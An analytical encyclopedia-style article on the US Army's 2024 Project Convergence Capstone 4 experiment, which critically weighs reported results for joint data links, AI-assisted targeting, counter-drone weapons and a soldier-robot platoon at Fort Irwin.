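# US Army Project Convergence Capstone 4 (2024) and its human-machine integration tests

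## What Capstone 4 was and what the public record contains

Project Convergence Capstone 4 was a military experiment that the US Army led in California from 23 February to 20 March 2024. It was the fourth main event of Project Convergence, a series that the Army began in 2020. Army Futures Command, the headquarters then responsible for modernizing the Army, ran Capstone 4. More than 4,000 people took part, from the US Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force and from six allied countries: the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France and Japan. In the first phase, at the Marine Corps base Camp Pendleton, they linked sensors and weapons that belong to different services and countries. In the second, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, infantry and armored units fought mock battles alongside ground robots and drones.

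### How Project Convergence began and grew

Gen. John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, announced the series in September 2020, citing the need for speed. He said that if the Army fought the next twenty years as it had fought the last twenty, "we're going to be too slow to be competitive", and that in some ways it was already too slow. The Army had separate teams working on long-range artillery, combat vehicles, aircraft, air defense and networks, and Murray also feared that their products would be of limited use unless they could exchange data with each other and with the other services (Reinier, 2020, *Campaign of learning*).

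The series therefore concentrated on the sensor-to-shooter chain, which runs from detecting and identifying a target to deciding what to do and firing a weapon. It was also the Army's part of a Pentagon-wide effort, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), to connect all the services and allies for command and targeting.

The first event, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, involved only the Army and about 500 people. The other services joined in 2021. About 7,000 people attended that year, including 900 data collectors, and participants tried about 107 technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022). Allies joined in 2022, and British and Australian officials at the event told Breaking Defense (2022) that they wanted to learn from it for their own programs. The Army held no capstone in 2023.

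*Transforming DOD*, the Army's wrap-up article (Murch, 2024), called Capstone 4 the largest Project Convergence experiment yet. That is hard to reconcile with the 7,000 people who took part in 2021, though Capstone 4 involved about twice as many technologies. The U.S. Space Force's *DAF delivers lethality at the speed of data during Project Convergence* used the narrower phrase "largest two-phase experiment to date". Capstone 4's successor in 2025 drew more than 6,000 people, according to The Watch (2026).

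### The two phases

Camp Pendleton was the command center for forces spread over a much wider area. Special operations troops scouted targets at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico while Air Force fighters patrolled near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Navy destroyers and smaller warships sailed between Hawaii and California. Artillery batteries were in Washington State and northern Australia, and the network reached as far east as New Jersey. According to American Legion's *Creating a ‘kill web’*, a report from both main sites, the distances were deliberately chosen to represent those of a war in the Indo-Pacific, where the Pentagon regards China as its chief challenge.

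The officers in charge gave two reasons for wanting all these forces on one network. The first was speed, because some targets are exposed for only 10 or 20 minutes. Maj. John Donaho of Army Futures Command said this left no time to relay a message through "15 telephone operators along the way". The second was to save missiles. Vice Adm. Michael Boyle, who led the Navy's part, said that services working from separate plans may fire two or three times at the same target. On a shared network, a commander can pick the single best weapon available from any service. In defense, a shared network can also help keep several ships and batteries from all firing at one incoming missile.

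Both phases included supply experiments. Uncrewed boats and drones carried equipment ashore. Experimenters aboard a Navy vessel also printed a repair part for an Army system and flew it to the beach by drone. Murch reports that this was the first Army part printed at sea.

In March the experiment moved about 150 miles northeast to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, where a resident unit plays the enemy and tries to win. Soldiers from the 82nd Airborne Division and other units took dozens of machines into the training grounds, and an experimental 18-soldier platoon ran many of them. Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman, the deputy commander of Army Futures Command and director of the experiment, said that robots able to work there could probably work almost anywhere. That inference is generous, because robots' performance in heat and dust is a poor guide to their performance in mud and forest.

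Murch puts the number of technologies at more than 200, and Defense News at more than 240, including allied equipment. Each new technology first had to pass a review board, then laboratory work and smaller experiments. Mindy Gabbert, who ran the experiment division of an Army research command, told Murch that many dropped out because they were immature or did not fill the gap the Army had in mind. Because the new technologies tested in California had already been screened, the failure rate there would understate the failure rate of military robotics and software in general.

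American Legion reports that the Army had planned to spend about $90 million on Project Convergence in fiscal 2024 and requested about $73 million for 2025. Both sums cover more than Capstone 4, because the series by then also included experiments within exercises in the Pacific and Europe. They are Army figures and do not show what the other services and the allies spent. Coffman said that the experiment was "worth every penny" but gave no measure of what the money had bought.

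### Human-machine integration and first contact

The second phase tested what the Army calls human-machine integration, which means organizing a unit so that soldiers and robots, on the ground and in the air, fight as one formation. Bomb-disposal teams had used robots for decades. But Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, whose office was to supply the prototypes, told Army Times in 2023 that "we don't fight as individual soldiers", and that the Army was therefore looking for the mix of machines and human decisions that makes a whole unit deadlier and harder to kill.

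The case for doing this comes mainly from Gen. James Rainey, who led Army Futures Command at the time. "We should never again trade blood for first contact," he told soldiers in the summer of 2023. First contact is when a unit first meets the enemy, and it is dangerous because the enemy has often seen the unit first. Rainey's examples were a roadside bomb, a minefield, an ambush and a river crossing, where an army should not find out where the enemy is by having soldiers on the bridge come under fire.

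Coffman told reporters that machines go ahead of the soldiers. If a machine spots the enemy, the unit knows where he is. If the enemy shoots a robot, he gives away his position, and the soldiers can move to a better one or attack before anyone has fired at them.

Rainey has since called this a "moral responsibility", according to the U.S. Army's *Rainey*. He was still making the case a year after Capstone 4, when Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* (2025) quoted him on sending robots to clear buildings. But he told the soldiers in 2023 that ethical decisions in combat stay with people, and that "we're never going to offload that on a robot".

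Few people would object to the aim. Whether robots can achieve it is a practical question, and the Army's own officials supplied most of the doubts:

- A robot that goes first has to be cheap enough to lose. Rasch said that driving off-road still depended on relatively expensive sensors, and he did not want a machine so costly that commanders would keep it out of danger.
- It has to get there. Alex Miller, technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, called ground robotics "a super hard problem" and compared it to the car industry's long pursuit of self-driving.
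- It should not cost the unit its riflemen. Many of these machines are teleoperated, meaning that a person drives or flies them from a distance, and every soldier at a controller is one who is doing something else. Miller told Defense News that the Army wanted the benefit without taking anyone off the line.

Coffman's reasoning also depends on the enemy either revealing himself or shooting. An enemy who stays hidden and lets the robots pass can still surprise the soldiers behind them.

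Benjamin Jensen, a wargaming specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was one of the few outsiders reporters consulted. He was optimistic about the idea but doubtful about the schedule, telling Defense News that outside a major war, armies often need years to build new kinds of units. Before the event, Willie Nelson, another deputy at Army Futures Command, had asked the central question of how much more effective a platoon becomes when it has the machines. Answering it requires a comparison, ideally of the same unit with and without robots against the same enemy.

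### Demonstrations, experiments and tests

Army officials used words like "demonstration", "experiment" and "test" loosely about Project Convergence, and the differences affect how much a success is worth.

A Pentagon prototyping handbook, reproduced in the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, distinguishes demonstrations from experiments. A *demonstration* shows whether a prototype can do what it was built to do, while an *experiment* uses prototypes to test a hypothesis and pushes them hard enough to find their limits. A successful demonstration proves that the prototype can work at least once, under conditions the organizers arranged. An experiment can succeed even when the equipment fails, if the failure is informative. Australian soldiers at Capstone 4 had to get used to this approach because their normal exercises exist to certify that a unit is ready,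 according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Diggers experiment to innovate in US* (2024).

A *force-on-force trial* adds an opponent who makes his own decisions. The robotic platoon trained against what Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, call a "free-thinking and unrestricted opposing force", then faced Fort Irwin's resident enemy unit during Capstone 4. Such a trial gives much better evidence about tactics than a staged assault, but a handful of battles by one hand-picked platoon cannot show how an average unit would do.

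Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines a formal *operational test* as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users", together with an evaluation of the results. The services must report those results to a Pentagon director who is independent of the officials who buy the equipment. For major programs, the law also bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to conduct the test, unless the Pentagon plans to have them support the system in combat too.

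During Capstone 4, programmers rewrote and redeployed some software 10 times in a single day, according to *Achieving digital integration across allies*, a DefenseScoop article by Nick Woodruff and Chris Compton, executives at Research Innovations Inc., a software company that took part. This is sensible in an experiment because engineers can fix faults as they find them. But it also means that a good result depends on the engineers on site as well as the software, and a unit at war may not have those engineers.

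Before the 2020 event, Ryan McCarthy, then Secretary of the Army, blurred the distinction between experiments and operational tests when he told reporters that Project Convergence was "a much more effective means for operational tests". Project Convergence may find problems faster than an operational test, but it lacks the independent evaluator and the obligation to report.

### Who described the event

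Most of the public record comes from the organizers. Army public affairs staff, whose job is to present the Army well, wrote most of the articles. Gray (2024), in *Network capability provides successful start to Project Convergence Capstone 4*, announced a success on 22 February, the day before the official start, because the allied networks had connected during preparations. Coffman, who directed the experiment, is also the source of many of the favorable judgments in the independent press. Defense Daily's *Officials Detail ‘Monumental’ Data Sharing Between Joint Force, Allies* reported a "monumental" improvement in linking sensors to weapons, which was the Army's assessment from a briefing at which he spoke.

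The other participants each emphasized their own role. Air Force public affairs wrote about the service's mobile command system. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian team plays pivotal role in US project* (2024) described a 15-person Australian network team as the "cornerstone for coalition integration", and dated the start of the series to 2022, the year allies joined. Forces News, which covers the British military, led with the 600 British troops and a robot carrying a machine gun. These accounts are reliable about who took part and what they brought, but less reliable about how well it worked.

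Admissions that cut against a writer's interest deserve more weight. Woodruff and Compton had software to sell and used their article to argue that the Pentagon should open its experiments to a wider range of suppliers, yet they conceded that some "scripting" of outcomes for high-visibility events "of course took place". They do not identify the events, so the remark cannot discredit any particular result, but it is a reason for caution about high-visibility ones. Young and Winstead want the Army to adopt robotic platoons, but their article is among the most useful sources on the second phase because it lists what went wrong.

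The closest thing to outside observers were journalists invited by the Army, who reported some failures, including a mine-clearing charge that did not explode. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence*, an introduction to its coverage of Capstone 4, notes that there were "fewer details and live exercises made available to the press" than in previous years. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* recounts that in 2020 the Army flew reporters to Yuma for the last day, where they saw two weapons miss their targets, and that Murray confirmed a lost network connection had caused one of the misses. The Army also said that year that it had cut its targeting time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In 2024 Coffman and Miller declined to give specific times because, they said, adversaries would learn too much. The concern is reasonable, but outsiders have only general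 descriptions and ratios that they cannot check.

Murch wrote two days after the event that the Army would analyze the data to guide its purchases and the design of its units. The Army does not appear to have published an official report of the results. No outside audit has done so either. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review of CJADC2 by the congressional watchdog, lists Project Convergence as the Army's contribution but does not assess Capstone 4.

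## Reported performance of data links, AI targeting software and counter-drone weapons

### From an F-35 to an Army missile

In the best-documented sensor-to-shooter chain from the first phase, a Marine Corps F-35 fighter found a target and sent the data to an Air Force battle management node, a unit that gathers reports from many sensors and helps direct weapons. An Army battery then fired a missile. American Legion reports that the whole sequence took seconds.

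The node was meant to translate data between the services' systems. Each service bought its sensors and weapons for its own purposes, so an Army launcher cannot normally use data from a Marine pilot's sensors. *Project Convergence Capstone 4 works to integrate joint, multinational defense systems* (Gray, 2024) quotes Maj. Morgan Huttes of an Air Force control squadron describing the same three-service arrangement. But Huttes was talking about air and missile defense, whereas American Legion describes an artillery battery hitting a target, so the two accounts may refer to different runs. Neither account identifies the missile or the target, or makes clear whether a real missile was fired. *Project Convergence Breaks More Ground* (2024), an article from the military communications association AFCEA, describes the threats in the scenario as simulated.

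The Army joined the services' networks using the Missile Defense Agency's Joint Track Management Capability, a data bridge that lets two otherwise incompatible networks exchange tracks, which are running estimates of where an object is and where it is heading. A launcher needs accurate tracks to hit a moving target. SpaceWar's *MDA Tech bridges gap between disparate sensors, fire control systems* (2021) reproduces the agency's account of a July 2021 flight test at White Sands. The bridge connected the Army's air defense network to the Navy's and added data from a Marine Corps radar, while a separate gateway supplied data from two Air Force F-35s. An Army Patriot interceptor then hit a cruise missile target while a second target missile attacked the system electronically.

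The bridge had worked at least once, under electronic attack, more than two years before Capstone 4. The scale was new in California. Coffman said that sensors from the Army and the other services could now pass data to a weapon in every service.

In DefenseScoop's *Data passed 'at a magnitude never seen before' at Army's Project Convergence* (2024), Coffman concedes that some cross-domain solutions, which control what may pass between networks with different security rules, "had to be reprogrammed to work". Older systems downstream also had trouble handling the volume of data. Engineers fixed these faults during the event. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Project Convergence Shows Progress, Data Translation Issues* describes similar trouble at an earlier event, where a Navy cruiser passed a missile track to a Patriot battery whose own radar could not reach that far.

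Vice Adm. Boyle saw Project Convergence as a way to test whether the sensor-to-weapon links that planners draw as lightning bolts on slides are possible. He brought warships and surveillance planes already in service, which makes the connections more convincing than a link between prototypes would be. The F-35 chain is a success by his standard, but that standard is modest because a commander also needs to know how often the link fails.

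### Automated steps and human decisions

Donaho said that under the old procedure, people relaying a sighting often had to retype it or copy and paste it. Software at Capstone 4 took over much of this work. The automation he described mostly handled clerical tasks before and after the decision to attack. Miller called some of the workflows "entirely automated", but a commander still made that decision, and Donaho described another person whose job was to press the button.

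Some of the gain had little to do with AI. Miller said in Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) that "a lot of it" came from not over-classifying information, which let soldiers send it to allies and other services without routing it through a person. The Army also replaced targeting slides and dashboards with a shared task board, modeled on the ones software teams use to show who is doing what. Releasing information automatically carries a risk, because a person checking it might have caught a mistake.

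Only a few AI decision tools have a documented place at Capstone 4, and nobody has published accuracy figures for them there:

- AFCEA reports that the forces used the Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE), a Pentagon effort to share data among major headquarters, at the event for the first time. Its software uses machine learning and predictive analytics.
- The Pentagon's AI office planned to try its first working version of CJADC2 there, according to DefenseScoop's *What’s next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability* (2024), and Defense One reported in March that the trial was under way.

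Breaking Defense later reported that this first version of CJADC2 had two main applications. One suggests which weapons to use against which targets, and the other shares intelligence and plans among major commands. Officials declined to discuss specific uses, so it is unclear whether anyone at Capstone 4 acted on a weapon recommendation from software or how often the recommendations were right.

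Miller named two other sources of data, a targeting ground station called TITAN and a reconnaissance jet called ARTEMIS. Soldiers at White Sands also used BEAST+, a backpack-sized direction finder, to locate radio signals and relay them to the command center at Camp Pendleton. Officials called this a milestone but gave no figure for the direction finder's accuracy.

### The speed and volume claims

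Miller said the time information took to get from a sensor to someone who could act on a target fell "at times" by "two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100. The figure therefore describes the best cases rather than the average.

The value of a 100-fold reduction in time depends on how long the old process took. If it took ten minutes, the new one takes six seconds, which could easily be the difference between hitting a mobile launcher and missing it. A reduction from one minute to 0.6 seconds would hardly matter against a target exposed for 10 or 20 minutes.

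Col. Matthew Rauscher, an Army official responsible for developing artillery capabilities, told reporters that his part of the experiment ran "from the point of sense to passing the data to the effector", meaning the weapon. The time from identifying a target to firing was not the objective. If passing the data used to take ten minutes, and deciding, aiming and the missile's flight took another five, cutting the ten minutes to six seconds would shorten the whole attack from fifteen minutes to just over five. A hundredfold increase in the speed of passing data would therefore make the attack only about three times faster.

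Reports differ on what Miller was comparing the new process with. American Legion quotes him contrasting it with "minutes of very human-central processing", while Defense One reports the factor of 100 as an improvement since the first Project Convergence in 2020. These are very different claims, because the Army had already announced a dramatic gain that year. Defense Daily's *Army Sees Success At Project Convergence With Future Tech Pushing Target Data* reported officials' praise for passing targeting data in seconds.

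The Army's 2020 figure was a cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, a factor of 60. If Miller meant a further hundredfold cut, the time would fall to 0.2 seconds, which is enough for a computer to forward a message but not for a commander to look at a target and decide. It is more plausible that Miller was comparing with the manual process, in which case the 2024 result is about as fast as the 2020 one. That would still be progress, though more in reach than in speed, because the 2024 network joined five services and several allies.

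It makes sense for the Army to keep the actual times secret, because an enemy who knew how long an American battery needs would also know how long his own launcher could safely stay in the open. That reason is weaker for the Army's decision to leave out how many times it ran each chain and how often the data arrived late, wrong or not at all. Those failure rates matter because a fast system is of little use if it sends the wrong coordinates.

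Officials also did not say whether anyone was jamming the network during the fastest runs. This is a serious gap because the friendly side lost a drone swarm to jamming in the second phase.

As a rough comparison, Defense One notes that some Russian artillery crews can target a Ukrainian position within three minutes of spotting it, relying on reconnaissance drones and practice rather than an advanced targeting network. Miller said that American targeting speed was competitive with that of adversaries, which is a much more modest claim than a hundredfold gain.

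According to DefenseScoop, Coffman said that the forces had moved ten times as much data as a year earlier, and that the bridge itself had carried ten times as much. But Murch and AFCEA both quote him as saying that the "threat envelope" was ten times larger, which seems to refer to the simulated attack. These increases may be related, since more simulated missiles produce more tracks to share. If so, the network handled a heavier load, but the organizers chose the size of that load.

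Coffman gave no units, so the tenfold rise could be in messages, tracks or bytes. The baseline is also uncertain, because the Army held no capstone in 2023 and the bridge had undergone only what he called a "nascent" test the year before. More data is also not always better for the recipient, who may get duplicate reports of the same ship.

Maj. Gen. Jeth Rey, who led the Army's network modernization team, said that getting the parts of the network to work together used to take hours or days and now took minutes. Setup time probably matters as much to a unit on the move as the speed of any one message. Rey had attended three of these events, but he too gave only a general impression.

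### What the allies connected

Australia sent about 120 soldiers. Their commander, Col. Casey Guidolin, called long-range fires a significant part of the contribution (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The 15-person network team kept the contingent connected to its partners and Australia, ran a help desk and shared a workspace with the British. A cyber specialist assessed the security risk of each new device before it joined the Australian network.

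Capt. Jack Hatton, an Australian officer who worked on connecting the forces' data links, told Santiago to expect "a melting-pot of problems" whenever new technology meets unfamiliar foreign systems (*Project Convergence Capstone 4 spurs joint and multinational force evolution through experimentation*, 2024). He did not list the problems or say how long the fixes took.

Britain had a head start on sharing data with the Americans. Breaking Defense's *How GIDE grows* (2024) recounts that at a GIDE trial in summer 2023, American organizers looked at British screens and realized the British could not see the data. Two trials later the sharing worked, and the Pentagon ran the next trial together with Capstone 4 to include more allies. Lt. Col. Mark Foote, a British interoperability officer, said the allies had made "significant progress toward a reliable mission partner network".

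Woodruff and Compton, the software executives, credit experimental software that Britain championed with speeding up the coalition's targeting work. They sell targeting software, so their praise is unsurprising. In their DefenseScoop article, they also write that getting companies to share data was harder than getting countries to do so. Nobody had set a mandatory standard, so each firm decided for itself whether cooperating was good for business. If Woodruff and Compton are right, better translation software will solve only part of the problem, and the Pentagon will have to write data-sharing terms into its contracts.

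Less has been published about the other allies. AFCEA reports that the US Air Force installed command software at the Canadian Air Defense Sector in February and linked it to four mobile command kits at the event. American Legion names New Zealand among the allies that exchanged sensor data. The published accounts include little about France and Japan beyond their names on the list of participants. Sweden is not among the six allies on the Army's list, but Schmidt (2024), in *Marines drive innovation, collaboration aboard Camp Pendleton for Army’s PC-C4*, includes it and quotes the commander of a Swedish marine regiment about taking part. Coffman mentioned only Britain and Australia when he praised the volume of data moved, so his claim does not show that all six allies could exchange targeting data.

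### Layered air defense

Layered defense means having different weapons available against the same incoming threat, so a second can engage if the first misses. Huttes said this raises the chance of a kill while using weapons more efficiently. These two aims can conflict, because firing more interceptors makes a hit more likely but empties the launchers sooner.

The Army's main tool for layered defense is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects air defense radars and launchers so that a battery doesn't have to rely on its own radar. *PC the 'ideal environment' to experiment with, grow AMD capabilities* (Whetston, 2024) describes how the Army made its trials harder over time. In 2021 it linked IBCS to the other services' tracking networks. In 2022 it increased the distances, added more nodes and switched from commercial to tactical communications for realism. The Army planned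 to enlarge the network again for Capstone 4.

It is unclear how much of that realism carried over to the rest of the 2024 event. Chief Warrant Officer Jeramy Cosner, a technology officer for the Army's network team, told Gray that many participants were using commercial communications. These may work well in California but be vulnerable in a war with China.

The Air Force's mobile command kits combined hundreds of data feeds into one air picture. The U.S. Space Force's *DAF delivers lethality at the speed of data* quotes Brig. Gen. Daniel Clayton on "several successful firsts" in cruise missile defense and joint targeting, but he did not say what they were. Murch also counts missile defense among the event's significant successes, but does not say how many simulated missiles got through. The 2021 flight test is more informative about missile defense, despite only one reported intercept,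 because the agency named the interceptor and the target and described the electronic attack.

Coffman did not think better interception would be enough. He told reporters that the United States must destroy launchers before they fire because potential adversaries have so many missiles. This is one reason the experiment put offensive and defensive weapons on the same network.

### Resupply by boat and drone

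The Marine Corps brought an uncrewed, semi-submersible cargo boat that sits low in the water to avoid detection. At Camp Pendleton it took supplies from the Resolution, a 254-foot landing vessel leased by the Marines, and carried them to shore or to another vessel. According to Defense and Munitions, the boat is intended to carry up to five tons over 2,000 nautical miles. The trips at Camp Pendleton were too short to confirm that range.

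The Marines also flew the TRV-150, a drone that lifts up to 150 pounds, between ships and the shore. It would need about 67 flights to move one full boatload, so it suits urgent items such as blood or spare parts better than bulk supply. At Fort Irwin, soldiers attached cargo beneath a Black Hawk helicopter in a test of autonomy software that the Army hopes will eventually allow uncrewed resupply flights.

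Schmidt writes that the landing vessel and the uncrewed boat "proved a viable alternative" for moving supplies along coasts. Maj. Dan Greenlee, who led the Marines' logistics experiment, called it a "limited technical assessment". His description fits the evidence better, since the Marines published no figures for cargo delivered or trips completed. Greenlee also told reporters that it had been a challenge to communicate with a commercially owned ship and even to know where it was.

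The Army's first Maneuver Support Vessel-Light, a small landing craft, never reached Camp Pendleton. Breaking Defense's *Water games* reports that the Army accepted the prototype on 5 February, but it developed mechanical trouble on the way and turned back. The project manager said such trouble was not uncommon in the first vessel of a class. A data network cannot prevent supply failures of this kind. The Army later considered cancelling the vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Army eyes cancellation of new logistics boat, halting TOW missile buys*.

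### Counter-drone weapons

The most specific counter-drone result comes from the weapon's manufacturer, EOS, an Australian firm with an American subsidiary. At Fort Irwin, EOS mounted a remotely controlled weapon station on a small Army cargo robot. The station had a 30mm cannon, a machine gun and four Javelin anti-tank missiles. EOS says the station shot down pairs of small drones at more than 300 meters and engaged ground targets with the cannon.

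Hitting two small drones from a light robot is a real achievement if the targets were maneuvering, because a drone that hovers or flies straight is far easier to hit than one that weaves toward the gun. EOS calls the targets "challenging and realistic", but also says the demonstration took place "under controlled conditions". It does not say how many pairs it engaged, how many rounds it fired, how often it missed or how the targets flew.

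Two drones flying at 45 miles per hour cover 300 meters in about 15 seconds, which leaves little time to hit one, turn to the other and try again after a miss. EOS says its weapon stations can typically engage targets at up to 800 meters with the machine gun and 1,200 meters with the cannon, but it does not claim to have demonstrated these ranges at Capstone 4.

L3Harris (2024), an American defense company, put sensors and jamming equipment on an autonomous combat vehicle. It says the prototype drove about 175 kilometers over six days and that people operated it from more than 26 kilometers away. The company describes early warning and electronic warfare but does not report that the vehicle detected or jammed any particular drone.

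L3Harris also says the trial showed how the range of such vehicles could grow by "several orders of magnitude". This presumably refers to what satellite links might allow in future, because if 26 kilometers were already a thousandfold increase, the previous range would have been 26 meters.

The DroneHunter, made by the Utah company Fortem Technologies, is a drone that uses radar to find an intruding drone, flies toward it and fires a net. This may be safer than gunfire near friendly troops or buildings. The evidence from Capstone 4 is an Army photograph from 18 March, which Bass (2024), in *U.S. Army Experiments with Human Machine Integration during Project Convergence Capstone 4*, captions as the capture of an "enemy" drone. The photograph supports one successful capture but does not show how many attempts came before it. Fortem has since announced a three-year, $18 million Army contract,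 according to DroneDJ's *This is how the Army plans to catch rogue drones* (2026). The contract suggests that the Army sees a use for the system, but it does not show how well the system performed in 2024.

The Army also tried its own system, the Family of Counter Unmanned Systems (FoCUS), on an eight-wheeled electric robot that accompanied soldiers on foot. An Army caption in Gizmodo's *Modular Counter-Small UAS System* describes FoCUS as "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in its operation. *C5ISR Center supports border operations with C-UAS technology* (Richardson, 2025) describes it as a medium-range, day-and-night system but does not report how many drones it detected or stopped at Fort Irwin.

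## Field trials of soldiers with robots at Fort Irwin

### The village assault

Defense News published an eyewitness account of an attack on a mock desert village at Fort Irwin. An infantry company hid in the surrounding mountains while two Ghost-X scout drones, small helicopters made by the American company Anduril, rose over the adobe buildings. A larger, eight-rotor drone dropped three 60mm mortar rounds on a roof, then released throwbots, hand-sized robots that roll along the ground and send back video. Robotic vehicles drove up and fired machine guns at enemy positions to cover the infantry as it moved in. A four-legged robot walked out of the smoke, giving soldiers at a distance another view of the village.

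Olay (2024) reports in *Promising experiment signals future integration of advanced tech into Army units* that Gen. Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, watched a light infantry company use robot dogs and drones in a simulated town, all on one simple command network, and called it "amazing". Miller, his technology adviser, carried a phone with an app that showed the positions of soldiers, robots and enemies in real time.

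The Army staged at least one such assault for an audience. On 18 March, Army Futures Command hosted senior American and allied leaders for a demonstration, according to a caption by Army photographer Douglas (2024), *Human Machine Integration Experimentation during Project Convergence Capstone 4*. The soldiers also knew the routine. Months earlier, Rainey had described a very similar attack by the same experimental company at Fort Moore, Georgia. According to Military Times, 20 soldiers and four robotic vehicles crossed open ground behind smoke laid by robots. Drones put small robots on the rooftops, and even smaller drones flew in through the windows and sent back a plan of the interior. Robot dogs then went in to look for hazards and enemy troops.

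Rehearsal is sensible when armed machines and soldiers share a street. But because the village assault was rehearsed, it is mainly evidence that the machines could perform their tasks in the right order, and only weak evidence that they would beat defenders trying to stop them.

The trials against Fort Irwin's opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, are more useful for that purpose. The robotic platoon fought under a cavalry squadron from Kansas and a battalion of paratroopers from North Carolina. It also joined what Young and Winstead call the Army's first battalion-level live-fire exercise with such a formation. A live-fire exercise can show whether a battalion can shoot and move among its own robots without hitting its own people, but the targets do not hide, jam radios or counterattack, as the opposing force can in simulated combat. It is unclear whether the assault that Defense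 News saw was part of the live-fire exercise.

### The robotic platoon

The Army chose the experimental company, part of the 29th Infantry Regiment, to form the platoon in September 2023. Young, who commanded the company, and Winstead describe its 18 members, all infantry soldiers, as the smallest number thought workable. The available people and equipment also shaped the design. The platoon had a headquarters and two sections:

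- **Headquarters, 4 soldiers.** The platoon leader and the platoon sergeant each had a light truck, so that they could be in different places during a fight. A radio operator drove one truck and another soldier drove the other.
- **Air section, 5 soldiers.** A "hunter" team flew one Ghost-X to find targets. A "killer" team had a drone that could drop up to four munitions, each about as powerful as an 81mm mortar round, and loitering munitions, which circle until the operator picks a target and then dive into it and explode. The whole section fitted into one truck.
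- **Ground section, 9 soldiers.** Three teams each ran an Origin, an experimental armed version of the Army's eight-wheeled cargo robot. Two of the teams also had a soldier who operated a robot dog. The section leader had two short-range scout drones, which the dog operators flew when they were not using the dogs.

Each Origin needed one soldier to operate the vehicle and another to operate the gun, so the three armed vehicles took six of the ground section's nine soldiers. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) quotes an Army official who acknowledged that some robots still took two soldiers each. The Army wants one soldier to control many robots. Until then, the platoon reduces the danger to soldiers more than the number of soldiers a battalion needs.

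In an attack, a line of drones went first, followed by a line of armed ground robots and then the infantry. The air section had to stop to launch a drone, but could then drive on while the hunter team controlled the drone. As the attack began, the killer team struck targets while the Ghost-X kept watching and checked the damage.

The ground section leader directed the Origins much as an infantry leader directs machine guns, controlling their rate of fire to keep the enemy continuously suppressed. The Origins could not drive with their camera masts raised or their tethered drones in the air, so the dog operators used short-range drones to observe ground that the Origins could not see. When the infantry had to clear a building, the dog operators joined the leading squad and sent the dogs to look behind walls and up stairs.

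Young and Winstead report that soldiers became proficient with the full set of machines in a week and mastered it, including troubleshooting, in about two weeks, with help from the manufacturers' representatives and Army technical trainers. The article does not define proficiency or mastery.

Learning to fight with the robots took longer than the lessons on the equipment. After those lessons, the company held exercises without troops to work out how robots would change the timing of an attack. It then ran force-on-force exercises at platoon and company level. About six months passed between the Army's choice of the company and the trials at Fort Irwin, so the two-week figure is a poor guide to how soon an ordinary battalion could use such a platoon well. That battalion would also need land, airspace and radio frequencies for training.

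### How autonomous the robots were

Most of the platoon's machines needed a person at the controls. Some of the drones could fly automatically between waypoints, positions that a person marks in advance, but they did not choose where to go or what to attack. The table is based on Young and Winstead's account.

| Machine | Job in the platoon | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost-X drone | Scouting for the company | Teleoperated or following waypoints |
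| Short-range drone | Looking into hidden ground | Teleoperated or following waypoints |
| Munition-dropping drone | Attacking from above | Flight control not specified |
| Loitering munition | Diving into a target and exploding | Soldier with a tablet |
| Origin ground vehicle | Machine-gun fire | One soldier for the vehicle, another for the gun |
| Robot dog | Scouting and searching buildings | Teleoperated |
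| Throwbot | Sending video from the ground | Teleoperated |

Young and Winstead also write that the Army had added an "autonomy kit" to its cargo robot. They do not explain what the kit could do, so some ground vehicles may have driven part of the way by themselves. But they do not describe any machine choosing a target. An Army caption reproduced in RobotShop's *U.S. Soldiers utilize ground robots during Project Convergence* describes soldiers who "enter commands for the ground robot to fire".

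The press and the Army's own photographers often used grander terms. Forces News' *Future war* describes a British vehicle with a machine gun as "autonomous". Hernandez (2024), in *Human integration experimentation in effect during Project Convergence*, uses the phrase "autonomous weapon system" in the caption to a picture of two armed British vehicles. Douglas mentions an "unmanned artificial intelligence vehicle". None of the three explains what the vehicles did on their own.

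People described the robot dog's autonomy loosely. American Legion called it "semi-autonomous", Young and Winstead called it teleoperated, and a British Army picture in The Defense Post's *UK Troops in ‘Major Warfighting Experiment’* is captioned "remote-controlled dog". These descriptions could all be true if the dog balanced and placed its own feet while a soldier steered it. Without details of how the British vehicles worked, "uncrewed" is a safer term for them than "autonomous".

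AI had a clearer role in a joint trial by Britain, Australia and the United States under AUKUS, their defense technology partnership. Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* reports that the trial took place at Capstone 4. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace. A team of specialists retrained the AI and loaded the new versions onto the aircraft. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* says the system allowed "a human operator to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground".

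The British government called the trial successful and said AI had reduced the time needed to identify targets, but it gave no times, error rates or number of targets. It also called the event the first use of autonomy and AI sensing "in a real-time military environment", though it noted that the three countries had run an earlier trial in the same series in April 2023. The claim to be first must therefore depend on a narrow definition of a military environment.

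O'Donnell, a historian with the Army's combat vehicle modernization team, writes in *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization* (2025) that the following year officials were still debating how much tactical autonomy would be acceptable in combat. They also had not agreed on which units should have robots.

### Results against the opposing force

Young and Winstead make their strongest claim about the air section, which they write had "tremendous success" in destroying whole platoons and armored vehicles before any soldier fired a shot. If it could do this regularly, an infantry battalion could break up an attack or weaken a defense while its soldiers were still out of sight. They also found that the scout drones handled wind better than earlier models did.

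Young and Winstead do not say how many platoons or vehicles the section destroyed. They also combine the results from Fort Irwin with those from earlier exercises, so the successes against the resident opposing force could be a small part of the total. Nor do they mention whether that force had jammers and counter-drone weapons, which could make the drones much less effective.

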